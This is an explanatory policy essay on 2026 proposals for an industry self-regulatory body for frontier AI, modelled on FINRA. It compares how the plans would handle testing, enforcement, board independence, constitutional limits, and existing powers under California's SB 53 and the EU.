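Google adopted the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. They would work from a fixed set of documents, let the developer deal with problems before they finished their report, and send the report to the FARO in confidence. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's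 president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary. OpenAI's blueprint that month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argued that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments".

In the meantime, the government was improvising. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and suspects that neither side liked working this way.

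On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body like FINRA in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an international forum like the one for atomic energy.

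Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and the SEC would oversee the new body, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public objections from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports only that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and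 Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, and the name SAFA became public on 24 September. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December there was no public sign of a launch, and the most detailed accounts of the plan were still those from September.

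| Plan | Government supervisor | Joining | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new agency | Compulsory | One board seat per member, plus independent directors |
| Google, June | An existing department, such as Commerce | Every developer of a frontier model | Independent directors and industry representatives |
| Hassabis, July | Federal, agency not named | Voluntary reviews first, compulsory later | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives |
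| Treasury-backed plan, July | SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas, July | An agency built around the government's AI testing centre | Compulsory | A board with an independent majority |
| SAFA, September | None | Undecided | Undecided |

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the developers' past pledges into concrete standards and decide which outside auditors were qualified.

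A tribunal could use all of this work, which would supply the common code that the developers lack and reveal breaches that outsiders can't see. But none of these tasks involves hearing complaints or punishing anyone. Stan noted on 28 September that SAFA's enforcement powers had yet to appear, and without them it would be a standards body inspired by FINRA rather than a copy of it.

The working group was also undecided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tests some models, but some of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. If SAFA ran the tests, it would be badly placed to hear a complaint about poor testing, because the complaint would be about its own staff.

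The people under discussion for scientific adviser raise a similar difficulty. One is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His board seat need not matter if he advises on test design, but it would rule him out of judging a case about OpenAI. The group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on its list.

Membership is just as unsettled. SAFA would itself set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The planners don't expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If SAFA leaves these developers out, its members will pay for precautions that some competitors can skip, but if it brings them in, three companies that sell access to closed models will have written the rules for competitors that give theirs away.

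Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis's essay had partly answered this objection by proposing board seats for open-source representatives, but the September reports don't mention such seats.

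### How Thomas's regulator would handle a dispute

Thomas's July article is the only one of these plans that describes enforcement in any detail. Under its plan, if a former employee complained that the testers didn't try hard enough, as in the earlier case, the regulator's enforcement staff would examine the developer's work and could test the model themselves. They would have less reason to defend the original tests because they would be separate from the technical staff who designed them.

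If the developer contested the examiners' finding, settlement talks would aim to fix the problem, perhaps with more testing. Thomas doesn't say who would rule first if the talks failed, but the developer could appeal that ruling to the regulator's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

The self-regulator would usually impose only the lighter penalties, such as extra tests. The supervising agency would handle cases that called for a large fine or for suspending a model already in use. This is a change from Thomas's April plan, which let the self-regulator suspend models itself.

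A dispute could take years to go through four levels of decision, but the delay would often hurt the developer. Under Thomas's plan, a model would have to pass its safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. A developer that disputed a failed test would be unable to use the model until the dispute was resolved, so it would have good reason to settle quickly.

Once a model is in use, however, delay favours the developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that when the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, development or deployment should stop until the dispute is settled. That would protect the public, but it would also let a weak complaint do a lot of damage, so the regulator would need a quick way to reject bad ones.

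### What a law could fix and what it couldn't

| Objection | Thomas's regulator | A voluntary SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Members can walk out | The law stops them | Deposits or prepaid fees might discourage them |
| Rivals would judge one another | An independent majority could decide | SAFA could appoint the same kind of board |
| Too few cases | Inspections supply work, though formal rulings stay rare | Members could agree to inspections |
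| Rivals might protect or attack one another | The supervising agency can step in | Nobody can step in |
| Experts disagree about measurements | The law can impose common tests but can't make them accurate | Members could agree on common tests, with the same weakness |
| Some evidence is classified | The government can clear the staff | SAFA would depend on the government's goodwill |

A board with a majority of independent governors would mostly solve the problem of finding judges. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 and 10. Suppose an AI board had seven independent governors and five from industry. In a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, all five industry governors could step aside and the other seven could still decide. SAFA could adopt this structure without a new law.

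Appointments are a weaker point. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants the companies to respect whoever gets the job, but this rule would let three of the five industry governors block a candidate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic. If each had a governor on the board, those three could block anyone with a record of being hard on Anthropic. The supervising agency could veto candidates, but it couldn't appoint someone the industry governors had blocked.

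A statute would also protect the regulator's income. Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no developer could cut off the regulator's funding by leaving. SAFA would presumably rely on fees from its members, who could bargain over them more easily because there would be so few members.

Thomas expects rivalry to help because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always want the regulator to enforce it. That is plausible, but rivalry could also produce selective enforcement, with each company pressing for the rules that hurt its competitors most. In response, Thomas would let the supervising agency punish the regulator for neglecting its duties and take action against developers directly. If the members of a voluntary SAFA quietly agreed to go easy on one another, no agency would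 have these powers to intervene.

A statute would help least with the measurement problem. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate is of little use if the model later changes. They propose that the new body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and should acknowledge that its early findings are provisional. Google's proposal to begin with procedural audits rests on similar reasoning. A panel could handle disputes about these processes, but it would rule on whether a developer had tested its model properly, not whether the model was safe.

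Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and eventually keeping some of them secret from developers, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But secret tests would be harder to challenge, because a developer that failed would want to see the questions. Time would also be short, since OpenAI released its Codex models about every seven weeks and a full 30-day review of each would have taken up 30 of the 49 days between releases.

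Handling classified evidence requires the government's cooperation, with or without a new law. Google assumes that the regulator's staff could get security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues want rules in place before the first sensitive finding. Under those rules, the public would see ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and a small group with clearances would see classified details. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. SAFA would face the same danger if it tested models itself, and a private body would have to defend itself against foreign governments.

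Thomas suggests a middle course between a voluntary body and a new statute, in which the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the standards. This would give SAFA a real penalty, at least against companies that want government contracts.

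### Three kinds of critic

FINRA's record gives some support to the prediction that the companies will capture their regulator. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA hadn't labelled a single firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but it based its list on public data that others can check.

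Companies can also capture a regulator by deciding what it regulates. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this complaint about the FARO. Thomas replies that compliance costs would hardly keep newcomers out, because frontier models already cost billions. This addresses the worry about cost but not the one about who decides what is regulated. Thomas gives that decision to the supervising agency, because established developers would have an interest in setting the scope to suit themselves, whereas SAFA would set its own scope.

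The constitutional critics have the opposite worry, that the regulator would be too powerful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that US courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the lawsuit that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expelling an AI developer or blocking its model could be equally serious.

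Closer government supervision makes the private body slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for having it. Cato shows how this happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, after the exchanges had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and rulings.

Cato proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject, with one for cyber risks and another for biology. Government would keep the power to fine developers or stop a release. Thomas's July division of penalties already does part of this. But the arrangement would suit a small industry badly if each body had to hear its own disputes. Even if the industry produced 15 cases a year, three bodies would hear only five each, and the same few developers would belong to all of them.

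The Washington Legal Foundation raises a more sweeping objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, because people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution requires. The foundation has made this argument in court in a case against the SEC, so Morgan is writing as an advocate on a contested question. Thomas relies on a private board to keep politics out of AI safety, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but can't dismiss a private board. Morgan objects to the independence that Thomas sees as a strength, because it would put the enforcement of federal law beyond the president's control.

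Because a voluntary SAFA wouldn't use government power, neither constitutional objection has much force against it. Thomas's regulator would be open to challenge in court because of the same features that would let it control a reluctant developer.

ARI argues that the government should do the regulating. A federal regulator would set the standards with advice from developers, and would never lower them. Private auditors might help later. Only the government could impose penalties, and in an emergency it could halt a model for 72 hours before going to court for an extension. This plan removes the conflict of interest more thoroughly than any board of independent governors could.

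The practical weakness of using a government body is hiring. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. ARI hopes to get around this by using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. If the government can't employ people who have worked for a developer, it will have trouble finding anyone who knows how the tests are run.

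### What officials can already do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. A California court can therefore already decide whether a developer has broken its framework, which is the main question an AI tribunal would exist to decide.

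The penalty is small, however. To reach the $200 million needed to deter the developer in the earlier example, the attorney general would have to prove 200 separate violations. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. ARI adds that state laws of this kind don't guarantee that a framework is any good. A bill in Congress would go further and have licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, nothing in the bill's text would make a company follow the auditors' advice.

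The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $30 billion in worldwide sales, the maximum fine would be $900 million, several times the amount needed to deter the breach in the example.

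A private body could still inspect developers before anything went wrong, answer questions about what a rule means, and deal with small breaches that no attorney general would take to court. It could also write the common standards that SB 53 lacks.

California's SB 53 might give SAFA's standards some legal force. The law requires a developer to explain how its framework takes account of industry best practice, and to follow whatever framework it publishes. If SAFA's members copied its standards into their frameworks, breaching those standards would probably also breach state law. SAFA could then refer a member that refused to cooperate to the attorney general, much as the US advertising tribunal refers advertisers to the Federal Trade Commission. The fine would still be small, and a member could delete the standards from its framework before breaking them.

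### Why the companies didn't use the forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already had staff, a budget and three years of experience. Thomas had suggested in April that the Forum become the regulator, but the three companies chose to start a new organisation instead.

The easiest explanation is that Meta has one of the six seats on the forum's board, and its chief executive was reportedly lobbying against a standards body. The other members would have had to persuade or outvote Meta to extend the forum. This doesn't explain why the reports leave out Amazon and Microsoft, especially as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed Hassabis's idea. Perhaps the planners thought three companies would agree faster than five.

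A separate body also makes sense if the companies want to keep exchanging confidential warnings through the forum, because members might withhold such warnings from an organisation that could punish them. The reports don't say whether the planners had this in mind.

The decision suggests that the forum's members did not much want to turn it into a regulator. It is weaker evidence that the three companies want someone to judge them. They have reportedly agreed to plan standards, audits and incident reports, all of which go beyond what the forum does, but they could have all three without facing a ruling against them. Someone who had worked with the forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.
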